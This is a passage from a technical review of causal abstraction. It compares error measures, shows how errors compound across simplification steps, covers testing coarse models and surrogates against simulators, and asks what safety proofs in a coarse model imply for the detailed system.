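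Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version, in which Bob's variable leaves little uncertainty about Alice's if the conditions nearly hold. But an exact natural latent exists only if X1 and X2 each determine some shared quantity and are independent given that quantity. For example, two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin are independent given the coin's unknown bias, but neither batch determines the bias exactly. The side that comes up more often is usually the same in both batches, but knowing it doesn't make the batches independent.

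If Alice is a human and Bob is an AI system, the theorem gives a condition under which a human concept such as temperature must be recoverable from the AI's own variables. That would help with learned world models, whose variables may not mean what their labels suggest, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the function that recovers the concept. It also assumes only that the two agents agree on observations, which implies little about interventions, as the drug example shows. An intervention can also destroy the natural latent. If somebody heats one chunk of the gas and not the other, the chunks no longer share a temperature, and neither chunk is enough to determine the other's temperature.

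## Measuring abstraction error and whether errors add up

Few coarse models of real systems meet any of these conditions exactly, so it matters how far they miss. The abstraction error is the distance between the results of the two routes through the commuting diagram. To measure it, a modeller has to choose how to compare two results and how to combine the comparisons across interventions and noise values. These choices can change which of two coarse models looks better. They also determine whether a modeller who simplifies a model in several steps can add up the errors of the steps.

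### Distances between states

Beckers and colleagues begin with a distance d between coarse states, such as the difference between two temperatures, and compare the models one noise value at a time. As before, low and high give the states that the two models reach, and σ pairs each low-level noise value with a high-level one. The gap between the two routes is

gap(u, i) = d(τ(low(u, i)), high(σ(u), ω_τ(i))).

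The coarse model is an approximate abstraction with error α if, for some σ, the gap is at most α for every noise value and every allowed intervention. An error of 0 means the coarse model is a τ-abstraction.

This error is the worst case over all noise values and interventions. If the noise values have probabilities, we can define two milder versions. The expected error averages the gap over the noise for each intervention and takes the largest average. The threshold error is the probability that the gap reaches a chosen size β under the worst intervention. Many methods that learn abstractions from data average over the interventions as well.

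Suppose three coarse models predict the temperature of a room under 100 equally common interventions. Model A is always off by 1 degree. Under every intervention, Model B is exact for 99% of random noise draws and off by 50 degrees for the other 1%. Model C is exact under 99 of the interventions and off by 50 degrees under the remaining one.

| Error | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
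| Worst case | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Expected, under the worst intervention | 1 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Probability of a gap of at least 10, under the worst intervention | 0 | 1% | 100% |
| Average over noise and interventions | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The worst-case error is the same for B, which seldom fails, and C, which fails whenever someone performs the last intervention. The expected error ranks B above A, which is the wrong order if a 50-degree error kills someone and a 1-degree error is harmless. The threshold error ignores everything below β, so A looks perfect with β = 10 and useless with β = 1. The full average rates B and C equally, and both better than A.

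Méloux and colleagues average over interventions because averages are easier to estimate from samples than maxima. But if the average error is ε, the error under an intervention that makes up a share w of the total can be as large as ε/w. For C, this bound is 0.5/0.01 = 50, which is C's actual error. The shares also depend on who chooses the interventions, so the average can change even if the models stay the same.

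The measured error also depends on the distance d, which Beckers and colleagues let the modeller choose. They point out that a researcher uninterested in people's gender could give that variable a weight of zero. Errors about gender would then not appear in any of the four rows.

Because σ pairs up noise values, these measures compare what happens in the same circumstances, as well as how often each result occurs. Suppose that half of all patients recover, and that in the detailed model a drug has no effect on anyone. In the coarse model, the drug cures everybody who would otherwise have stayed ill and makes everybody else ill. Half of the patients recover in both models, with or without the drug, so no trial could distinguish the models. But whichever σ we choose, the models give different outcomes for each patient either with the drug or without it. If d is 1 when the outcomes differ, the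 expected error is therefore at least 1/2. An expected error of zero does imply that the two models give the same distributions under every intervention. Beckers and colleagues state that the converse also holds, but this example shows that it doesn't.

### Distances between distributions

The alternative is to compare the two distributions over coarse states and forget which noise produced what. Three measures are common. For distributions P and Q:

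- The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any one event.
- The Kullback-Leibler divergence is KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).
- The Jensen-Shannon distance is √(½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)), where M is the average of P and Q.

The square of the Jensen-Shannon distance between two distributions, P and Q, is the amount of information a result gives you about which distribution it came from, when a fair coin toss decided between them. Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues (2023), in *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions*, define the abstraction error as the largest Jensen-Shannon distance over all effects of interventions in the coarse model. They use it to combine expensive experiments on battery coatings from laboratories in France and the UK. According to Méloux and colleagues, other recent work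 averages the Kullback-Leibler divergence over interventions.

None of the three measures reflects how far a predicted value is from the true one. If the room is certain to reach 20 degrees, the total variation distance is 1 whether the coarse model predicts 21 degrees or 80 with certainty. The measures can also be small when the coarse model is badly wrong about a rare event. If an accident has a probability of 1% and the coarse model gives it 0.01%, the model understates the risk a hundredfold, but the total variation distance is about 0.01 and the Kullback-Leibler divergence about 0.04. The divergence becomes infinite only if the coarse model treats the accident as impossible.

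Rischel and Weichwald accept the loss of scale and give two reasons for not using a distance between states. First, choosing a distance means deciding how much each coarse variable matters before deciding which coarse variables to have. Second, anyone who knows enough about a model's use to choose a distance could test the model on that use directly. The first reason is weak when people pick a coarse variable because they care about it, such as the temperature of the room they are in. The second is better, but a direct test on one task doesn't help much when the model has to support many decisions.

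### The model with one state

An abstraction can also have a small error because it discards information. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) gives the example of a laboratory that wants to simplify its model of smoking and lung cancer. A model with two variables, smoking and health, has an error of about 0.385. A model with a single state contains no information, but its error is zero because both routes always end in that state.

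This is the extreme case of a general tendency. Merging states never increases the total variation or Jensen-Shannon distance between two distributions, because it discards detail that could help tell them apart. Searching for the coarse model with the smallest error therefore tends to lead to models that predict very little, unless the search also rewards detail.

Zennaro and colleagues respond with a second measure, information loss. To calculate it, one takes an intervention on the detailed model, translates it into the coarse model, computes the result there, and translates that result back by spreading each coarse state's probability evenly over the detailed states it represents. The information loss is the distance between this and the detailed model's own result. It is never smaller than the ordinary error, and it is usually large for a coarse model with a single state, because the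 even spread is the same whatever the intervention did.

The two measures can favour different models. In one simulation, Zennaro and colleagues let an algorithm choose the state map and one of three candidate mechanisms linking smoking to a health index. Choosing for a small error gave close agreement on the index. Without smoking, the index was 1 in 60.7% of cases in the detailed model, once coarsened, and in 60.0% of cases in the coarse model. With smoking, the figure was 79.7% in both. They then used the coarse model for part of a longer calculation, the probability of a car accident, which meant translating the health index back into detailed variables:

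| Probability of a car accident | Without smoking | With smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed model throughout | 67.9% | 76.6% |
| Through the coarse model with the smallest error | 25.6% | 34.1% |
| Through the coarse model with the smallest information loss | 42.7% | 68.0% |

The model with the smallest error did much worse here, although neither did well. The even spread partly explains this, and Zennaro and colleagues concede that it may be physically meaningless. A small error supports conclusions about the coarse variables but does not justify inferring the finer details from them.

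### Shifts in the environment

All of these error values also hold only for a particular noise distribution, which can change after the measurement. An exact transformation needs to hold for one noise distribution, while a uniform transformation needs to hold for all of them. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* proposes an intermediate requirement that the error stay small for every noise distribution within a chosen distance of the observed one.

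The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. With a finite sample, this amounts to letting an adversary shift the noise values of both models, up to a fixed total amount for each. The method looks for the linear state map T that minimises the error after the most damaging shift. For each intervention i, let m(i) be the mismatch between the two models on the original data. The paper proves that the worst-case error is at most the average over interventions of

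(m(i) + r_high + r_low × ‖T‖)²,

where r_high and r_low are the permitted shifts in the coarse and detailed noise, and ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which T can lengthen a vector. That factor depends heavily on the kind of summary. Adding up 100 variables gives ‖T‖ = 10, and taking their mean gives ‖T‖ = 0.1, so the same disturbance below can do a hundred times more damage to a total than to a mean.

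The paper proves that a suitable radius for the permitted shift covers the true noise distribution with high probability. For d above 2, where d is the number of variables in the larger model, this radius shrinks with the sample size N like N to the power −1/d. With ten variables, halving the radius takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much data, so the guarantee will be loose for a detailed model with many variables.

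In tests on simulated linear systems, a version of the method without robustness did slightly better when the test data were nearly clean, but its error rose quickly as the share of disturbed data grew. On a non-linear simulation of lung cancer, the robust version did better even when the data were nearly clean. Its advantage was less clear on real battery data. With every sample disturbed, the average error was 320 without robustness and 297 with the radius that the theory recommends, and both figures had standard deviations of around 150. On images of coloured digits, the error was about 22,200 without robustness and 215 with it, though a simpler method that used only observational data had an error of 471.

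The method accounts for the worst shift in the noise but averages over interventions. Model C, which fails under one intervention in a hundred, could therefore pass with a good score no matter how large the radius is.

### Approximating before and after abstracting

People seldom go from a detailed model to a coarse one in a single step. A physicist who derives the gas laws first assumes that molecules collide without friction, then replaces their energies with a temperature. If every step is an exact transformation, so is the whole chain. Beckers and colleagues show that when one step is exact and the other is an approximation, the result depends on the order of the steps.

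Suppose the exact abstraction comes first, and the modeller then replaces the exact coarse model with a simpler one whose predictions always stay within α of the exact model's predictions. The simpler model has an abstraction error of at most α, because the exact model's predictions equal the coarsened truth.

Now suppose that the approximation comes first, as with the gas. The modeller replaces the true detailed model with an idealised one that is always within α of it, and then abstracts the idealised model exactly. The error is now at most kα. Here k is the largest value, over all noise values and allowed interventions, of the ratio

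distance between the two coarsened states / distance between the two detailed states.

The factor k appears because α measures a distance between detailed states, and the state map can increase that distance. Suppose an idealised model underestimates the emissions of each of 100 factories by 1 tonne. The ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the two detailed states is √100 = 10. The total is off by 100 tonnes, so k is at least 10 if the state map takes the total, whereas the mean is off by only 1 tonne. If the state map has a threshold, k can have no upper limit. For example, if an alarm counts as "on" above 60 degrees, an error of 0.01 degrees can switch it from off to on. If the distance between off and on is 1, k is then at least 100, and it must be larger still because even smaller errors near the threshold can switch the alarm.

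The two results are special cases of one inequality. If the first step has error e₁, the second has error e₂, and the second step's state map stretches distances by at most k, then

total error ≤ k·e₁ + e₂.

If a third step also stretches earlier errors by a factor of k, the bound becomes k²·e₁ + k·e₂ + e₃. For k = 10 and three errors of 0.01, the bound is 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.11, and nearly all of it comes from the first step. In a long chain of such steps, accuracy matters most at the detailed end, where people are least able to check it.

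Some approximate abstractions don't split up like this. Beckers and colleagues give an abstract example, which can be illustrated by a firm whose orders determine its production and whose production determines its deliveries. A coarse model combines orders and deliveries into a single variable, "sales", and keeps production separate. Setting sales now changes production, because it sets the orders, and setting production changes sales, because it changes the deliveries. Beckers and colleagues allow only models without such cycles, so the grouping causes an error that no choice of equations for the two coarse variables can remove.

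For constructive abstractions, one can always split the error the other way, by finding an altered detailed model that the coarse model abstracts exactly. The theorem that proves this puts no limit on how much the altered model differs from the original, so it is only partly reassuring.

### Two air conditioners

With distances between distributions, stretching is no longer a problem, but adding up can still fail. Rischel and Weichwald show this with a room that has two air conditioners. Each has settings from 1 to 100, chosen independently and with equal probability, and the temperature is a whole number n from 1 to 100. Its probabilities are proportional to

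- 1/n² if both units are set to 100
- 1/n³ if only the first unit is set to 100
- 1/100ⁿ if the first unit has any other setting.

The first simplification removes the influence of the second unit on the temperature and otherwise stays as close to the detailed model as it can. When the first unit is at 100, the second is also at 100 in 1% of cases, so the simplified model mixes the first two distributions in the proportions 1% and 99%. The second simplification removes the influence of the first unit as well. It uses 1% of that mixture and 99% of the third distribution, whatever the settings. If somebody sets both units to 100, the three models make these predictions:

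| Temperature | Detailed model | Without the second unit's influence | Without either influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 83.0% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 15.3% | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| 3 or more | 23.5% | 6.6% | 0.1% |

The detailed model gives a temperature above 1 in 39% of cases. For the last model, Rischel and Weichwald print 0.01%, but their own distributions give 0.01 × 17% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 1.2%. The slip doesn't affect the divergences, which come out as printed:

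| Measure | First step | Second step | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.22 | 0.39 | 1.52 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Total variation distance | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.38 |

Somebody who tolerated 0.22 and 0.39 might expect a total of no more than 0.61, and the true figure is two and a half times that. One can see why by writing P, Q and R for the three models' distributions, from the most detailed to the simplest:

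KL(P, R) = KL(P, Q) + Σ P(x) ln(Q(x)/R(x)).

The last sum is the second step's divergence with the logarithm weighted by P(x) instead of Q(x). The logarithm is about 2.3 at a temperature of 2, 4.3 at 3, and 4.6 above that. Q gives these temperatures a probability of only 17%, so the second step's error looks small, at 0.39, when weighted by Q. P gives them 39%, which raises the sum to 1.30. The first step had already understated the probability of the temperatures where the second step's error is largest.

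Rischel and Weichwald prove that for any small ε and any large K, there are three distributions for which each step has a divergence below ε but the two steps together have a divergence above K.

The paper describes KL divergences of 0.22 and 0.39 as fairly small, which is debatable. The first step alone cuts the probability of a temperature above 1 from 39% to 17%, and few people would call that a minor change to a forecast. The total variation distances show the size of the change more clearly, and in this example they add up exactly because every step moves probability in the same direction. If only the KL divergences are available, they still give an upper bound, since the total variation distance is never more than √(KL/2). The bounds for the two steps add up to 0.33 + 0.44 = 0.77, which is valid but about twice the true value.

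### When errors add

Rischel and Weichwald define the error of a simplification as the largest Jensen-Shannon distance over every intervention on every set of coarse variables. The comparison is between the coarse model's prediction and the coarsened result of the detailed model, with the low-level intervention drawn from their intervention kernel. Their composition theorem says that for finite models without cycles,

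error of both steps together ≤ error of the first + error of the second.

The simplest model's prediction differs from the middle model's prediction, coarsened once, by at most the second step's error. The middle model's prediction differs from the detailed model's, also coarsened once, by at most the first step's error, and coarsening both again can't enlarge that difference. By the triangle inequality, the simplest model's prediction therefore differs from the detailed model's, coarsened twice, by at most the sum of the two errors.

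The argument needs only a distance that obeys the triangle inequality and that coarsening never increases. Total variation also qualifies. The Kullback-Leibler divergence does not, because it violates the triangle inequality. Coarsening can increase the Wasserstein distance when the state map can stretch distances between states, though Rischel and Weichwald note that it becomes usable if one forbids such maps. Otherwise, errors add without a factor k only if the measure does not depend on how far apart two states are.

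The sum of the errors from each step is only an upper bound on the total error. Zennaro and colleagues point out that a second step can undo the mistakes of the first, so the final model can have a smaller error than the intermediate one. The bound also becomes uninformative after enough steps. If each step has a total variation distance of 0.05, the bound reaches 1 after 20 steps, and the distance between any two distributions is at most 1.

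The proof also relies on measuring error by the worst case over interventions. An intervention on the simplest model can correspond to any intervention on the middle model, so the first step must be accurate for all of them. Average error doesn't give the same guarantee. Suppose the first step is exact for 99 out of 100 middle-level interventions and completely wrong for the last, so its average total variation distance is 0.01. If the second step is exact but the simplest model's only intervention corresponds to that last one, the two steps together have an error of 1.

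Méloux and colleagues say that their averaged error preserves the composition of valid abstractions. This holds for exact abstractions because an average can be zero only if the error is zero under every intervention that has a positive probability. For inexact ones, average total variation distances add up provided that the second step uses the middle-level interventions with the same frequencies as the first step's average. If it uses some of them up to c times as often, the bound becomes c·e₁ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the average errors of the first and second steps. In the example, c is 100, so the bound is 100 × 0.01 + 0 = 1.

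### Parts that pass and a whole that fails

Zennaro and colleagues prove that a coarse model can have a nonzero error overall even when each of its mechanisms, checked separately, has zero error. Checking mechanisms one at a time saves work but can therefore miss errors, even when the coarse and detailed models have the same variables. In their counterexample, the detailed model has X affecting Y, Y affecting Z, and X also affecting Z directly, while the coarse model leaves out the direct effect.

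A machine with a switch and a relay fits this pattern. The switch is up or down with equal probability, the relay copies it, and the machine runs if the two are in the same position. In the coarse model, the relay copies the switch, and the machine runs half of the time whatever the positions of the switch and relay. Setting the switch has the same effect on the relay in both models, so the first link passes. The second link also passes, because if we set the relay, the switch matches it half of the time and the machine runs half of the time, as the coarse model predicts. But if we set the switch, the relay copies it and the machine always runs, while the coarse model still predicts a probability of 1/2.

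A coarse model can also pass separate tests of two causes and still be wrong about their joint effect. Suppose two independent switches are each up half the time, and a lamp is on whenever their positions match. Setting either switch alone leaves the lamp on half the time, so a coarse model in which neither switch affects the lamp passes both tests. But setting both switches determines whether the lamp is on. Zennaro and colleagues give a version in which a hidden common cause produces the same failure.

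For this reason, their overall error covers every pair of non-overlapping sets of coarse variables, one to intervene on and one to observe. Ten coarse variables have 57,002 such pairs. Zennaro and colleagues suggest shorter lists of pairs for people who know which effects they need. The shortest list checks each variable only against its direct causes, and the machine with the relay would have an error of zero on that check.

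## Testing a coarse model against a detailed one

Anyone who can run both models can look for failures like these by intervening at random in each and comparing the results. Méloux and colleagues did this for ten simulated systems with well-established coarse models. They wanted to know which measures can tell a valid abstraction from a broken one, so they also broke each abstraction on purpose, usually in several ways:

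| System | Detailed model | Coarse model | One of the broken versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 interacting particles | Ideal gas law or van der Waals equation | The gas is too dense for the law |
| Predators and prey | Individual animals | Equations for the two population sizes | Prey reproduce 1.5 times too fast in the equations |
| Heat in one dimension | 1,000 drifting particles | Heat equation | Heat never spreads in the equation |
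| Heat in two dimensions | A vibrating 16-by-16 lattice | Heat equation | Heat spreads ten times too fast in the equation |
| Magnet | Atoms with magnetic spins | A rigid lattice of spins | The coupling between spins is twice too strong |
| Small transformer | A network that ranks numbers | The ranking program from which a compiler built the network | The program ranks in reverse order |
| Genes in a fly embryo | Several genes in each of six cells | A signal in one cell switches on a gene next door | The map points to cells that aren't neighbours |
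| Adder | Individual wires | Arithmetic on two-bit numbers | OR replaces XOR |
| Half-adder | Transistor voltages | Logic gates | OR replaces XOR |
| 6502, an early microprocessor | Transistors or gates | Gates or instructions | One bit of a register is stuck at 0 |

(XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.) Other broken versions add noise to the detailed model.

Méloux and colleagues ran more than thirty measures on these pairs. To pass, a measure had to give valid abstractions an error of at most 0.10 and broken ones at least 0.15. Some measures only compare the two models' outputs on ordinary inputs. Others compare how strongly the outputs respond to each input, or check whether the coarse variables can be read from the detailed model's internal states. Causal measures, which set variables inside both models and compare the results, separated valid from broken abstractions best.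 Several of the other measures gave high errors even to valid abstractions.

The comparison favours causal measures by design, because a valid abstraction here is one that predicts the effects of interventions.

### Six hidden failures

Méloux and colleagues also built six small failures that are hard or impossible to notice from the outputs on ordinary inputs. In the table, x is the input and m is an intermediate step:

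| Failure | Detailed model | Wrong coarse model | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause | An unmapped resource multiplies the number of prey | No resource | Change the resource |
| Leak | m = x, y = m OR (a XOR b) | m = x, y = m | Change a or b |
| Wrong step | m = 2x, z = m + 3 | m = 3x, z = ⅔m + 3 | Look at m or set it |
| False link | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | Set m |
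| Unreachable value | m is always 0 or 2, y = 1 if m is at least 2 | y = 1 if m is at least 1 | Set m to 1 |
| Missing link | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | Set m |

Interchange intervention accuracy, the usual test for neural networks, caught only the false link and the unreachable value. It missed the wrong step because it copies m from another run of the same model. The detailed model receives 2x and the coarse one 3x, but both produce the same output. Setting m to 6 in both models would reveal the error, because the detailed model would output 9 and the coarse one 7.

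The leak is harder to find. The coarse model contains only X, M and Y, and its author has declared the unmapped variables a and b irrelevant. Both normally stay at 0, so y equals m, as the coarse model predicts. The outputs differ only when m is 0 and exactly one of a and b is 1:

| m | a | b | Actual y | Coarse prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
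| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

As long as a and b stay at 0, no number of interventions on x, m and y will reveal the leak.

### Disturbing what the coarse model leaves out

Méloux and colleagues therefore propose a measure that also intervenes on unmapped variables, the Causal Abstraction Error. One version works like this:

1. Choose at random how many coarse variables to set, which ones, and their values.
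2. For each of them, choose at random a detailed state that has the chosen coarse value.
3. In some of the runs, also overwrite every unmapped variable with random noise.
4. Run both models. The coarse model receives only the interventions from step 1, since it has no variables for the rest.
5. Coarsen the detailed result and measure its distance from the coarse model's result.
6. Average the distances over many runs.

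The other version starts with random interventions on the detailed model and translates them into interventions on the coarse one. In both versions, if the unmapped variables don't matter, overwriting them changes nothing and the error stays low.

In the leak, random values make a and b differ half of the time. If m is also 0 half of the time, a quarter of the disturbed runs give the wrong output. Without step 3, a and b stay at 0 and the measured error is 0. For the hidden cause, the error is near 0 without step 3 and near 1 with it. Only the versions that include step 3 detected all six failures.

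The test should not overwrite every variable that lacks a coarse counterpart, though. Some of the adder's wires carry intermediate results, and overwriting those would change the sum even though the coarse model is correct. Méloux and colleagues label such wires "internal" and exclude them from the test. This makes sense for an adder because its design is well known. But labelling a and b "internal" would hide the leak, so the test depends on a judgement about which variables take part in the calculation.

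The ten larger systems provide little evidence about step 3, because almost none of them have unmapped variables to disturb. Méloux and colleagues say that only the adder and the gene network have any, but they also describe the adder as having none. In the gene network, the unmapped variables are outputs of a single update, so overwriting them could hardly affect anything else. The evidence for step 3 therefore comes mainly from the two small failures designed to require it.

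The tests on the larger systems also show little about different ways to implement the same coarse intervention, because nobody sets individual molecules or transistors in them. The gas simulator outputs pressure, volume and temperature directly, and the state map passes these numbers on unchanged. The processor's simulators share the same registers.

### Thirty tests or three million

In most of the systems, about 30 random interventions were enough for the Causal Abstraction Error to distinguish valid from broken abstractions almost every time, with or without step 3. Méloux and colleagues report four exceptions:

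- The gas needed more, because its simulated measurements vary a lot from run to run.
- The versions without step 3 never found the leak.
- When the gene network was noisy, starting from detailed interventions took longer. This method often picks values near the boundary between two coarse values, where a little noise puts the result on the wrong side.
- For the unreachable value, step 3 made detection harder. The noise sometimes pushed the valid model into the unreachable region too, which raised its error.

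These results come from comparing many scores for an abstraction known to be valid with many scores for one known to be broken. Someone testing a single new model has no valid version to compare it with, so they must judge its score against a fixed threshold.

The figure of 30 also depends on how often the broken models are wrong. Suppose that a coarse model is wrong in a fraction p of the cases a tester might draw, and that one such case is enough to expose it. The probability that n independent tests all miss the error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05, which for small p requires

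n ≈ 3/p.

| Share of cases in which the model is wrong | Tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

Thirty tests without an error therefore only make it unlikely that the model is wrong in more than about a tenth of cases.

Méloux and colleagues checked this law on transformers that rank lists of numbers. Their wrong coarse model makes a mistake only when the first number is the smallest, ranking it highest instead of lowest. In a list of ℓ different numbers, this happens with probability 1/ℓ. For lists of 2 to 15 numbers, the number of tests needed for a 95% detection rate was roughly 2.5ℓ, and the factor approaches 3 as the lists get longer. The number of tests needed depends on how rare the error is, not on how large or complicated the network is.

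Random testing is useful for finding common errors in a large system, but it is a poor way to rule out a rare disaster. If each run of the detailed model takes a minute, three million runs take almost six years on one computer. Leaks can easily be rare enough to need that many runs. With random settings, a leak that opens only when 20 unmapped switches are all on would open in about one in a million disturbed runs.

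A tester who suspects where the error lies can sample there more often and use far fewer tests. If this makes a one-in-a-million case a thousand times more common, about 3,000 tests are enough instead of three million. Méloux and colleagues recommend research on sampling that adapts to earlier results, but such methods need some sign of where to look, and in the 20-switch example there is none until all the switches are on. The value of p also depends on how the tester samples, so an agent that chooses its own interventions may run into the same error far more often.

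### An epidemic on a grid

A detailed simulator can help to build a coarse model as well as to test it. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators*, train surrogates, which are cheap models that stand in for an expensive simulator. Their simulator is an epidemic on a square grid. Each cell is a person who is susceptible, infected or recovered, and at each step:

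- A susceptible person with k infected neighbours becomes infected with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ.
- An infected person recovers with probability β.
- A recovered person becomes susceptible again with probability γ.

If α is 0.2, for example, someone with two infected neighbours becomes infected with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. A lockdown sets α to 0 for about five steps and then restores it.

The state map counts the people in each of the three groups but discards their locations. Locations affect the spread because ten infected people in a tight cluster have fewer susceptible neighbours than ten scattered ones. Because the counts alone don't determine what happens next, Dyer and colleagues aim for a small average error instead of an exact transformation.

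They compare three surrogates. The first uses the classical equations of epidemiology, which assume that everybody mixes with everybody else. The second passes the results of those equations through a neural network, and the third uses a neural network alone. For each surrogate, another network learns the intervention map, which translates α, β and γ into suitable values for the surrogate. The state map stays fixed, so training can't change what "infected" means.

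Dyer and colleagues train each surrogate on 1,000 simulator runs with random values of α, β and γ. The "observational" training runs have no lockdowns, and the "interventional" ones include lockdowns that start at different times. They admit that both names are misleading, because somebody sets the parameters in every run. The table gives the mean squared errors on new runs, as medians over five repeats:

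| Surrogate | Tests with lockdowns: trained with them | Tests with lockdowns: trained without | Tests without lockdowns: trained with them | Tests without lockdowns: trained without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 8.2 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 4.4 |
| Equations and network | 3.4 | 18.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Network | 3.5 | 49.4 | 4.1 | 2.9 |

(The values are in tenths. By the formula in the preprint, this error can't exceed 2, so 22.4 and 49.4 are impossible and the scale must be wrong, but the ratios should still be meaningful.)

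Training with lockdowns reduced the error on tests that included them by a factor of 2.7 to 14. On runs without lockdowns, it more than quadrupled the error of the surrogate that used the equations alone, which apparently wasn't flexible enough to fit both kinds of run well. Dyer and colleagues describe the increase in error on runs without lockdowns as minor, which is fair only for the two surrogates that contain a network.

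The errors could mislead a policymaker about the effect of a lockdown. When a lockdown starts at step 7, infections in the simulator fall. The combined surrogate predicts this if it was trained with lockdowns. If it was trained without them, it predicts that infections will rise for a while and then return to roughly the course they would have taken without a lockdown. That training covered every constant value of α, including values close to 0, but never a value that changed during a run.

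In the longer 2024 version, *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues also check whether the surrogates rank policies correctly. In the simulator, any lockdown leads to fewer infections than none. The network trained without lockdowns ranked "no lockdown" best in one of five training repeats and never ranked it worst. No surrogate trained with lockdowns ranked it best, but the equations still failed to rank it worst in two of five repeats. Policymakers mostly need to choose between options, so this check may be more useful to them than the squared error. Dyer and colleagues suggest it as a benchmark for later work.

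The 2024 version adds an ecosystem of grass, sheep and wolves, to which bears return at some point. Training on the relevant intervention reduced the squared error by about 80% for the equations, 50% for the network and 20% for the two combined. The size of the benefit varies a lot with the system and the surrogate.

The epidemic surrogates run about three times faster than the simulator. Training one takes 1,000 simulator runs, so it saves time only after about 1,500 uses, even without counting the rest of the training time. The method would be more useful for slower simulators.

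Dyer and colleagues also prove that the share of interventions with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at least ε is at most C/ε. Here C is the surrogate's average cross-entropy, which measures how poorly it predicts outcomes, including their unavoidable randomness. But in the epidemic study, the best surrogate has a C of about 1,990, so the theorem guarantees only that at most half of the interventions have a divergence of 3,980 or more. The corresponding bound on the total variation distance already reaches 1, the maximum possible distance, at a divergence of 2. The guarantee is therefore too weak to be useful for these surrogates, and the evidence for them comes entirely from the test runs.

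### Interventions nobody sampled

All three surrogates did better on tests without lockdowns if they had been trained without lockdowns. A tester with only those tests would have chosen the models that predict poorly under lockdowns, and more tests of the same kind would have made the tester more confident in that wrong choice.

The same problem arises in the gas example, but with conditions instead of policies. At low density, the ideal gas law predicts the pressure with an error of about 0.02. When Méloux and colleagues compressed the gas to more than nine times that density, the error rose to almost 1. The van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size of the particles and the attraction between them, stayed accurate at higher densities than the ideal gas law but had also failed by that point. Tests at low density don't reveal these failures, although a physicist who knows why the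 law holds could predict them.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) extends the surrogate method to models that treat a group as a single agent. In its example, the detailed model contains the citizens of several countries and their voting rules, while in the coarse model each country chooses its pollution level in response to the others. According to the paper, such a surrogate can help when the detailed model is a black box in which nobody can simulate new interventions. But then nobody can check the surrogate's results for those interventions against the detailed model. The example is a proof of concept, and its coarse model would need other supporting evidence before anyone relied on it for a new policy.

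Even a complete set of tests compares the surrogate only with the simulator. On the epidemic grid, people can infect only their immediate neighbours, and a lockdown stops all transmission at once, a simplification that Dyer and colleagues themselves call crude. A surrogate that matched the grid perfectly would be wrong about a real epidemic in the same ways, and no complete simulator of a real epidemic exists to test it against.

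## What a proof in the coarse model says about the detailed system

Suppose a coarse model has passed its tests, its error has a known bound, and a verifier proves that an AI system is very unlikely to cause harm in that model. According to *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025), a property that holds in the model also holds in the world if certain assumptions connecting the two are true. Causal abstraction theory makes some of those assumptions precise enough to calculate with. Most of the calculations follow easily from the definitions and are not published theorems about safety. The closest published results concern expected rewards, Markov chains and learned policies.

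### Harm that the coarse model can represent

Let B be the set of harmful detailed states, and H the set of coarse states that the safety specification forbids. Harm can be read off the coarse state if a detailed state is harmful exactly when the state map sends it into H. In an exact transformation, we then have, for every allowed intervention i,

P(i)(B) = τ(P(i))(H) = Q(ω(i))(H).

The first equality holds by the definition of a pushforward, and the second by the definition of an exact transformation. Harm therefore has the same probability in both models. If a verifier proves that this probability is at most one in a million in the coarse model, the same bound holds in the detailed one.

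The first equality fails when a single coarse state contains both harmful and harmless detailed states, which can happen even when the abstraction is exact. In the example of two factories and two towns with equal column sums, emissions of 2 and 4 give the towns pollution levels of 4 and 8, while emissions of 4 and 2 give them 5 and 7. Mean pollution is 6 in both cases, as the coarse model predicts. But if people fall ill when pollution in their town exceeds 7.5, only the first case is harmful, and no proof about the mean can distinguish the two cases.

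A cautious specification would forbid every coarse state that contains at least one harmful detailed state. If τ(B) is the set of those coarse states, then

P(i)(B) ≤ Q(ω(i))(τ(B)).

This can require a much stricter limit. Someone who knows only the mean has to allow for all the pollution falling on one town, so the mean must stay at or below 3.75. With 100 towns, the limit on the mean would be 0.075.

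A coarse model can also omit harm altogether. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that leaving out childless variables, which affect nothing else in the model, always gives an exact transformation. But the harms people care about are often childless, such as an injury at the end of a long chain of causes. A model without a variable for injuries can therefore be an exact transformation of the detailed model and still be useless for proving that nobody gets hurt.

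Dalrymple and colleagues guard against this by requiring the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the safety specification. They also warn that proxies may track harm well until somebody optimises for them. Mean pollution is such a proxy, because a company that has to lower the mean may find it cheapest to clean up one town and neglect the other.

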